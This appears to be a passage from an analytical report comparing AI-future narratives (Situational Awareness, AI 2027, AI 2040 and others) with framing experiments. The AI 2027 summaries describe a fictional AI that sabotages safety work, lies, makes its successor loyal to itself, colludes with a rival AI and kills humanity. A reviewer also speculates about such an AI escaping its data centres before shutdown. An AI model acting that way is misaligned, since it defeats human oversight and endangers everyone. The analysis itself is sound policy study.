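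Deogin argues that Aschenbrenner tells the national version of the story and so makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Part of the evidence is a count of 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". That is a crude measure, particularly as Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligence. His own summary is better evidence. Its three tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". Only the last tenet includes danger to humanity in general.

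Sears's cases offer limited support for the claim that talk of national survival undermined cooperation. Governments that already distrust each other are more likely to talk this way and less likely to cooperate, so distrust may explain both. The cases also differ in what countries would have had to give up to cooperate, and protecting the ozone layer didn't require any country to give up a weapon.

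Another of Deogin's objections is harder to answer because it accepts Aschenbrenner's goal, which is for the United States to build a lead and then give up some of it for safety. A government that has spent trillions of dollars to stay ahead, and has told its public that second place means ruin, would then have to decide that it was safe to slow down. Security establishments are bad at recognizing that they have already won. Deogin points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and that American officials during the Cold War believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

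Deogin also accused Aschenbrenner of hardly considering a pause or international cooperation. In the comments, Stephen Clare replied that the post treated the matter as a choice between narratives and neglected the incentives governments face, and he quoted Aschenbrenner's passage on why a treaty would be unstable. Deogin admitted missing this passage but still thought the dismissal needed a much better justification. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation. The accusation is therefore fair for a pause but somewhat overstated for a treaty. Deogin also argued that the reasoning on pauses is circular, because Aschenbrenner uses national security to rule them out and then uses their failure to support treating AI as a national security matter.

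Other commenters responded to the same text in different ways. One agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis and was already planning around it, but thought he had written the series to make its forecast come true. Another had come to see national security as the path most likely to succeed, but became less sure after reading Deogin. A few forum users don't represent the whole readership, and close reading can't show what other readers did. Better evidence comes from the record of how *Situational Awareness* was received in Washington and from an experiment that gave experts an excerpt from it.

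### Does The Project follow from the premises?

One way to test a recommendation is to change a single premise and see whether the recommendation still makes sense. Kannegieter supposes that AGI arrives ten years later than Aschenbrenner expects, which gives researchers a decade to do technical safety work and governments a decade to build trust. Nationalising the laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers would then be needlessly drastic, and could hold back the work that makes AI safe.

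In August 2024, Kannegieter argued that AI would take longer because language models could not reason, citing their failures at multiplying five-digit numbers and solving abstract puzzles. Models have since become far better at both, which weakens that argument. But the case for the Project still depends on a short deadline, and Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he says that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

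Aschenbrenner's argument also needs alignment to be fairly easy. He is optimistic that researchers can align systems slightly smarter than people, and that those systems can then work out how to align their successors. He calls this "muddling through" and concedes in a note that it is in some sense a terrible plan. If solving alignment takes ten years instead, a two-year lead would be nearly useless, because the winner would end up with the same uncontrollable system the loser would have built.

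The other test is to keep the premises and add an option. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. Deogin replies that nuclear-armed states would anticipate this. They might attack the leader's project early, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes. Or they might agree that nobody should build superintelligence, since neither side could be sure of winning. Aschenbrenner's premises therefore also support a treaty, provided that each side could catch the other cheating.

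His passage on treaties does not discuss inspections, but some of his own figures suggest that cheating would be difficult. The largest cluster he describes would draw 100 gigawatts of power, which is hard to hide from a satellite. However, a country that had already built such clusters for ordinary business could quickly switch them to a secret project, and better algorithms would reduce the hardware needed to cheat.

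Aschenbrenner's premises make a good case for tighter security at AI companies, and probably for some government role in running it. To accept The Project, readers also have to agree that every alternative is hopeless. He argues carefully that a treaty is hopeless, but he barely makes that argument about a pause.

### Amodei's coalition and the later delay

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits of AI, and its political recommendation takes up only a small part. Amodei imagines AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and suggests that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can still change how likely the risks are. He therefore tells readers early on that the technology is coming and that they can influence only its side effects.

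Democracy is the exception, because Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour it. He therefore thinks that democracies will have to act. His best guess at how is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep its rivals from getting the equipment they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its opponents would do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

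Aschenbrenner's plan has the same sequence, gaining the lead first and making the deal afterwards. But *Situational Awareness* presents the future as a war that the reader must help to win, while Amodei describes cures and growing prosperity, which the reader would like to have soon and share widely. Companies such as his own still have a role in the future he describes. A reader who accepts his premises would probably stop considering slower development, since each year of delay would mean deaths that the cures could have prevented. The reader would probably also stop considering an arrangement that included China as an equal from the start.

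The premise that AI won't protect democracy by itself gives democracies a reason to act, but not a reason to choose the coalition in particular. For that, they must also believe that they can hold a lead and that China, once it falls behind, will accept terms rather than race harder. Amodei presents the strategy as a guess and gives these assumptions much less space than he gives medicine.

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still argued that the world could not stop AI or slow it much, because authoritarian countries would carry on, though he thought chip restrictions could give democracies some time to be more careful. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company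 also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

Amodei's 2024 essay hardly mentioned the possibility of a company slowing down on its own. Two years later he was doing it, which is a real change in the available options. The practical effect looks small, though. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay also doesn't mean that Amodei has given up on the coalition. A company that believes it is ahead can use a few weeks of its lead to work on safety, much as Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do.

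### Narayanan and Kapoor's slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about mixing forecast and advice. They present "AI as normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They count electricity as a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Use changes most slowly. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Hospitals and courts have further reason to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes there can ruin lives. The paper argues that if AI spreads at this pace, people will remain in control and have decades to fix what goes wrong.

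Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb accidents and attacks whatever their exact form, for example through better software security. They oppose "nonproliferation", which would limit powerful AI to a few approved developers, because they think governments couldn't enforce it for long and it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a handful of safeguards. More generally, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

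In this future, regulators, employers, hospitals and workers all make decisions that matter, while in *Situational Awareness* they mostly wait for the outcome. But a reader who accepts the premises will stop preparing for emergencies. To that reader, both a crash project and a halt seem like overreactions to something that will take decades.

The remedy follows quite well from the premise about slow adoption, as long as the harm comes from people using AI. Aschenbrenner's argument instead depends on AI research inside the companies that build AI, which don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks there as well, so the disagreement is about how quickly AI can speed up its own development. If they are wrong about that, resilience would still help, but probably not enough, and their essay gives a reader little idea of what to do next.

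### Yudkowsky and Soares's halt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers train modern AI systems by adjusting vast quantities of numbers that nobody can interpret, rather than designing them piece by piece, and a system that behaves well in training may still have learned to want something strange. A superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would easily defeat them. *The Problem*, an online essay, makes a similar case that a superintelligence would easily defeat people. AI already writes far faster than people do, its working memory can be far larger, and engineers can quickly redesign it, which might let it improve itself in a feedback loop.

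*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date for the catastrophe it predicts. It compares the outcome to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. This uncertainty makes the book's argument urgent without a deadline, because if nobody knows which step will be fatal, the only safe time to stop is now.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls on governments to agree that nobody may build superintelligence, and to put all powerful AI chips where inspectors can monitor them. It suggests a cautious threshold of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, so owning a ninth without monitoring would be illegal. Research on more efficient AI methods would also be illegal. If a country built a forbidden data centre and refused to stop, the book says other countries should be willing to destroy it. It gives political leaders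 the decisive role, but also asks journalists to cover the subject and ordinary readers to contact their representatives and protest.

Of the four remedies, this one follows most directly from its premise. If superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, it hardly matters which country or company builds it first. Readers who agree will stop comparing American and Chinese AI, and will see little point in safety work at companies that keep racing. But the argument depends almost entirely on that premise. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has to weigh it against the benefits that Amodei describes and the danger of a war over a data centre.

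That lower figure also bears on Aschenbrenner's objection that a country could gain too much by breaking a treaty. In the version of the earlier game where racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4, suppose racing has a chance c of causing a catastrophe, scored at −10. Breaking the treaty is then worth 5(1 − c) − 10c, or 5 − 15c, which is less than 4 once c is above one-fifteenth, or about 7%. On this scoring, governments wouldn't have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty to keep to a halt, because a 10% risk would be enough.

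The result depends on how much worse leaders think a catastrophe would be than losing the race. In that game, a state that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0. If leaders have come to see defeat by China as no better than extinction, they will score the catastrophe at 0 as well. Breaking the treaty is then worth 5(1 − c), so c would have to be above 20% to deter them, and a 10% risk no longer does.

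## Close reading of AI 2027, AI 2040 and a government scenario set

*AI 2027* is a story, so any advice in it has to come through the plot: who gets to decide, what they know at the time, and what happens to them afterwards. Readers of an essay like *Situational Awareness* can instead find its premises and dispute them one at a time.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies in a crisis. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

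The AI 2027 team first reached an ending in which humanity dies out. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and that they wrote a second one because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in *Footnotes*, admit that this was harder because they had to get to a good outcome from a difficult position. The team forecast the first ending but wrote the second to reach an outcome they had already chosen, a difference that is easy to miss because the endings look like a matched pair.

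### One vote, two endings

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China is short of advanced chips, and in 2026 its government begins to nationalise the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. Chinese spies later steal one of OpenBrain's models.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 by September 2027, and the system is better at AI research than any human. An older system monitoring it finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. After the uproar, the White House sets up a joint committee of officials and executives to oversee the company. Researchers warn the committee that Agent-4 may be trying to take over. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that OpenBrain's rival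 DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the government's trust. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a sham peace between their countries and merge their interests in a new AI, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build systems that reason in plain English so that people can check what the systems are planning. The president gets five rival American companies to give up their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain's aligned superintelligence later makes a secret bargain with the misaligned Chinese one,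 which betrays its own government. The story ends with a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

### What the two endings have in common

Both endings leave the decision to about ten people. Before the vote, many members of Congress want to stop AI, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, but the work continues. In one line of a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to intervene. They may well be right, but a reader who works for a senator might want to see the argument.

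In AI 2027, the American lead is always narrow enough to frighten people. In the race ending, it is two months at the time of the vote and three months soon afterwards. In the slowdown ending, it disappears for a while because OpenBrain goes back to build safer systems, then returns because OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. The team expects the United States to stay ahead in the near future. In *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander directs readers to the article "Why America Wins" for the reasons.

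The slowdown ending therefore looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety and still wins. Anyone searching *AI 2027* for a remedy could easily conclude that the United States should pool its computing power, pause briefly, then beat China. Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated this reading. They put a note headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation" beside the vote, and another reminder at the end.

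A treaty comes up again and again, and somebody always turns it down:

- In August 2027, American diplomats study arms control for AI, but officials prefer to widen the lead, and Chinese approaches get nowhere.
- In the race ending, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them.
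- In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. The two governments do nothing, because neither trusts the monitoring or wants to be seen giving in.
- Two months later, an AI adviser offers the president a compromise as one of three strategies. He chooses to win instead.

In *AI 2027*, the governments sign a treaty only after AI systems have negotiated it for them. The scenario therefore includes a treaty as an option, whereas American journalists in 1991 left out a settlement between Iraq and Kuwait. But the characters reject that option earlier, and readers have to guess whether the team agrees with them.

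In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government keeps asking for a slowdown, mainly because it is losing, and the American government keeps refusing. This is unusual, since in most race narratives the rival will never agree to stop. An American official who believed the story should think Chinese restraint more likely than before, which is a reason to hold back in the first version of the earlier game. The race ending also gives racing the worst possible payoff. However, the same official would read about China stealing models and preparing to invade Taiwan, which are reasons to distrust it. A Chinese official who believed the story would expect Washington to reject even a generous offer.

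The plot of AI 2027 also makes safety hard to separate from American victory. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds an aligned superintelligence and the Chinese government falls. The Chinese system is misaligned in both endings. Someone who remembered only the slowdown ending could conclude that the outcome depends on which country wins. The race ending contradicts this, since everybody dies even though OpenBrain is ahead throughout.

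### Does the story make a race look inevitable?

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, criticised *AI 2027* on social media shortly after it appeared. Jessica quotes the post and discusses it with Huang in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thinks the team's emphasis on research and forecasting credentials makes the events look almost inevitable, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI. Huang asks why the team, if it really hopes to avoid this future, doesn't draw attention to the points where people could change it.

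Huang found nothing in the scenario to act on, despite working in the field, and a friend in AI safety found it depressing. Huang found the 6–4 vote particularly bleak, because two people changing their minds would decide between extinction and a flourishing galaxy. Huang observed that players in the team's war games could see what followed from each choice, whereas readers get only one path at a time. Jessica suggested a version in which readers could make the choices and compare the results.

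Kokotajlo replied to Huang online. In Huang's account, Kokotajlo said that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said that recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a handful of powerful people. Huang thought this reasoning made sense but that Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence, and wondered why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and recommendations together.

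In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny mixing prediction with recommendation in order to bring the prediction about, and say they hope none of it happens. There is no reason to doubt them, but they are answering a charge about their motives, and Huang's charge is about effects. A forecast can help cause an outcome that its writers hope to avoid, just as a rumour can cause a bank to fail even if the person who started it sincerely hopes the bank survives.

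The team's invitation to disagree is a better answer. They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and a rival story can show readers that events could go differently. For example, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) keeps much of the setting but gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain could easily shut Agent-4 down. With these changes, a vote by one company's committee would have much less effect on the outcome.

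A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes almost the opposite complaint to Huang's. Writing in a personal capacity in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the reviewer calls the race ending the only realistic path and the slowdown ending an "exercise in hope". The reviewer expects that if one country stopped to rebuild its models, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, determined developers would take the models elsewhere. The reviewer thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

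The reviewer also points out that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that a committee might shut it down and would probably escape from its data centres first. If so, publishing the slowdown ending makes that ending a little less likely, much as a trading model can stop working once everyone uses it.

On self-fulfilling prophecies, the reviewer agrees that people must not assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But the reviewer thinks forecasters should still say what they believe is true, and that governments are more likely to give up racing if everyone can see why it ends badly.

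Huang expects a bleak forecast to discourage readers, while the reviewer expects a clear account of the danger to help them cooperate. Huang's only evidence is one discouraged friend, and the reviewer offers no evidence. Kokotajlo seems too modest about his influence in one respect. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, report millions of readers, including the American vice-president, though people can read a forecast without changing their minds.

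### The year in the title

The AI 2027 team explained in a November 2025 note that its median estimates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. Kokotajlo later recalled in a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog that his median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2030 or 2032.

MIRI's reviewer explains how the most likely year can come before the median. A forecaster who always picks the most plausible next step leaves out every surprise, because each one is unlikely. But some surprises will happen, and a war over Taiwan or a strict new law can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. The reviewer predicted that people would later judge the scenario too fast, and wished the team had made its caveats more visible.

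In December 2025 the AI 2027 team published a new forecasting model with later dates. By January 2026 press coverage was making this small revision look larger than it was, partly because reporters measured it from the year in the title. In Japan, 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported a delay of about four years. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a report in The Guardian, said in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the end was coming later and AI would not destroy the world soon. Antena 3 did quote Kokotajlo's explanation that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start and were now a little later still.

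The estimates then moved back towards 2027:

| Date of estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely 2027, medians from 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | May 2031 in the published model, late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 for every author of the update |

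The evidence changed too. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantifiable measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July their provisional figure was 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had meanwhile moved Kokotajlo's forecast date for automated coding more than a year earlier, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the team's estimates slightly earlier again.

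The largest change came in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, which they had not expected. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

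A reader who followed only the title would have thought the forecast was refuted in January and vindicated in November. Both impressions would have missed the actual estimates, which were spread over several years and referred to different milestones. The November forecast is also conditional on a default path in which nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, which a year in a title can't convey.

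### AI 2040 and the agreement that AI 2027 left out

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published fifteen months after *AI 2027*, contains the recommendations Kokotajlo had promised. He and his colleagues call it the least bad plan they know of. They again wrote a detailed year-by-year story, this time with more than a dozen technical supplements.

Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story begins in much the same situation as *AI 2027*, but the American government has unusual foresight and makes only good choices. Other governments pursue their own interests, which sometimes means trying to thwart the United States.

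In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China. China accepts, partly because it shares the fear of losing control and partly because it is behind, so that an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither side trusts the other, and the team therefore tried to design an agreement that would survive attempts to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make these chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two.
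2. They find the existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

A government that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips would have about one hidden chip for every 66 in the open. The team calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

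That figure helps explain why the plan ends in 2040 and not in a permanent halt. Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement would collapse, as arms control agreements often do. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Eventually the hidden chips would also become dangerous, and better algorithms would let people train powerful AI on ordinary laboratory equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares would address the algorithms problem by banning research into more efficient methods. Alexander thinks stopping such progress entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, or a general economic slowdown.

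"Slow" is relative here. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the team's economic model, the world economy still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably consider extremely fast.

The same courses of action look very different in the two scenarios:

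| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with China | Officials reject it until AI systems negotiate one | The president proposes it before superintelligence exists |
| Length of the slowdown | A few months, at one company | About ten years, in both countries |
| Rival companies | OpenBrain absorbs the American ones in the slowdown ending | Several companies in several countries continue under inspection |
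| Main obstacle to monitoring | Neither government believes that it would catch cheating | The team designs it on the assumption that both will try to cheat |

In both scenarios, China is behind and would welcome a slowdown. In one, the American president refuses to stop while he is winning, and in the other, the president offers a deal. The two documents suggest that the American government is the main obstacle to an agreement, though this is not easy to notice from the title or plot of *AI 2027*.

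### Could the plan work?

The plan in *AI 2040* depends on an American president agreeing to a deal with China, which is the step the team explains least. The further ahead the United States is, the more China wants a deal and the less reason the president has to offer one. This is why there is no treaty in *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* assumes a wise president. That assumption is defensible, since every recommendation relies on somebody behaving better than expected, but it means the scenario can't show that Washington would agree, only what might follow if it did.

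In his comment on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Tóth Csaba points out the missing government takeover and doubts that American politicians would see the issue in the right terms. By 2028 they would have to believe in a race to superintelligence and treat AI and China as a single problem, when most now treat them as two. He also doubts that a government could keep a deal with China while leaving superintelligence in private hands.

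Tóth points out that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry in emergencies, to carry out a takeover. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the same law to pool the rival companies' computing power. The team's earlier scenario therefore already included a version of the option Tóth says is missing.

The monitoring technology may also come too late. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that it would take one or two years to prepare. The plan assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, which leaves enough time. But in November Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. If they are right, AI may be running most AI research before the inspectors have their equipment. The governments could still begin by counting chips and restricting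 sales, but for a while they would have to trust each other more than the plan intends.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a more modest reason for publishing the plan. He recalls Kokotajlo saying that it should serve as a floor for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be at least as good as the plan's. The plan could be useful in this way even if no government adopted it. It would also give readers what Huang found missing from *AI 2027*, a particular decision to ask for and a person to ask.

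### Five futures, or one followed in detail

Two days before *AI 2040* came out, the British government published five scenarios with a different purpose. The Government Office for Science offers them as a structured way to explore plausible futures and make policy more robust, according to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026).

Suppose a ministry plans to retrain 50,000 office workers a year. Officials could ask how the scheme would perform if AI replaced few jobs, if it replaced millions within two years, or if a foreign supplier cut off access to its models. They might find that the training, which takes three years, would be too slow in every future where AI replaces jobs quickly, and shorten it. They don't need to agree on the default path, because they are looking for a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if another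 policy would do better in one of them.

A reader of five scenarios has less reason to take any one future as settled. But whoever chooses the five also decides which futures a policy is tested against, and a policy can pass every test because nobody included the future in which it would fail. Tucker's study of the World Health Organization illustrates this risk, since the organization's foresight exercises seem to have fitted the priorities it already had. Officials can also treat the five futures as equally likely when they aren't, or prepare only for the most comfortable one.

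The AI Futures Project recommends a more laborious test called scenario scrutiny, which challenges anyone with a proposal for making advanced AI go well to write a concrete scenario in which governments and companies try it. A slogan such as "slow down if the models become dangerous" leaves out who decides that they are dangerous, what a company's rivals do while it slows down, and how anyone checks. A writer who has to describe what happens the following month must answer these questions or notice that they have no plausible answer.

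As part of the test, the project counts it against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from how its incentives would lead it to behave. The objection isn't fatal if the writer can explain why the actor would do so. Amodei's coalition is weak where it relies on China accepting defeat on the coalition's terms, and Aschenbrenner's plan is weak where it relies on a victorious America giving up part of its lead. *AI 2040* does better on China, because it explains at length why China would sign, but worse on the United States.

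One reader of the proposal objected that the incentives test was useless for leaders like Donald Trump, who may change policy over a personal insult. The project answered that it doesn't assume governments are rational, and that a writer may rely on irrational behaviour if there is an argument for expecting it. Another reader argued that every scenario implicitly gives some people the authority to decide, override others or go unpunished, and that writers should say who has this power. This would be a useful addition to *AI 2027*, where much depends on an unelected committee.

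Scenario scrutiny can make a plan look better than it is, a risk that the British method largely avoids. Someone who wants the plan to succeed can write each step so that it works, and the detail may persuade readers more than it should, because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one. Under the project's proposal, writers would publish their scenarios, which would at least let others look for weak steps. Asking the plan's opponents to write the scenario would be a harder test.

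## Laboratory experiments on framing and on imagined scenarios

Psychologists test whether framing changes people's minds by randomly assigning them to read different wordings or imagine different futures, then comparing their answers. Most of these experiments are about epidemics, crime or elections, and most take only a few minutes.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group of 152 read the possible results described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

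| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do (78%) |

The two rows describe the same programmes, yet support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

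They explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. As a rough illustration, let the value of a gain, or the badness of a loss, be the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people has a badness of 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a badness of only 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

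A writer on AI can often choose the reference point. In the contest version from the start of this report, the United States has a lead it could lose. Prospect theory predicts that readers will be more willing to gamble, for example on a crash programme, if every cautious option looks like a loss.

The framing effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found a standardized effect size of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. The effect hardly differed between the United States and other countries, or between laboratory and online participants.

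The problem became topical in the spring of 2020. In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of 0.69, slightly larger among people who were more worried about the virus. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports that in the full survey from which they drew their sample, 66% chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths, a gap of about 30 points instead of 50.

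The two wordings may not be quite equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. The psychologist David Mandel argued that the effect shrinks or disappears once the wording is exact. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived more precise wording.

It's less clear whether knowing about the effect protects people. In the study by Rachev and colleagues, the wording had less influence on the roughly 7,000 participants who recognised the problem. But *Online panels in social science research*, which compared groups recruited online, found that earlier exposure made no difference.

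A more realistic problem doesn't reliably remove the effect either. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 to imagine running their state's pandemic policy, with 600 lives a week at stake. The two wordings produced a gap of only about five points, which could have been chance. The gap looked larger among participants who had lost someone to Covid or were losing sleep over it, but there were too few of them to be sure. However, most other experiments from the same year, whether about Covid or an invented disease, produced effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues had found.

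Gaines had changed the wording as well as the setting. Participants in the lives-saved group read that an option would save 200 "of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 easier to notice. Writers of long documents can do the same by giving both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it.

### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

The most familiar metaphor in AI policy is probably the race, but the best-studied metaphors are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one with the same statistics that called it a virus infecting the city.

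When the students suggested what the city should do, 74% of those who had read about a beast wanted tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Among those who had read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of all the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, while most pointed to the statistics.

In a second experiment, changing a single word from "beast" to "virus" produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. The word's position also seemed to matter, since it influenced which aspects of crime people wanted to investigate when it came at the start of the report but had no effect in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising what people read after it. If so, the metaphor of a race may influence readers more when it opens an essay than when it closes one.

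In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then reported four experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, the largest with 1,026 people, and found no effect of the metaphor used for crime. They had added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime raised support for enforcement whichever version people read.

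Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the disagreement arose from how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. Steen and colleagues had counted these programmes as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done earlier, but by 2014 people saw them more as social reform. Pooling data from both teams and counting the programmes as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement. Under the old count, the virus group had chosen enforcement more often than the beast group.

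A result is fragile if reclassifying one answer reverses its direction, even when there are good grounds for the change. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran a new experiment with 521 people and only two options, police patrols and education. This time, 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. In a small German replication, *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), Christmann and Göhring also found a difference in the original direction, but it was significant only when they used a lenient test and left out mixed answers.

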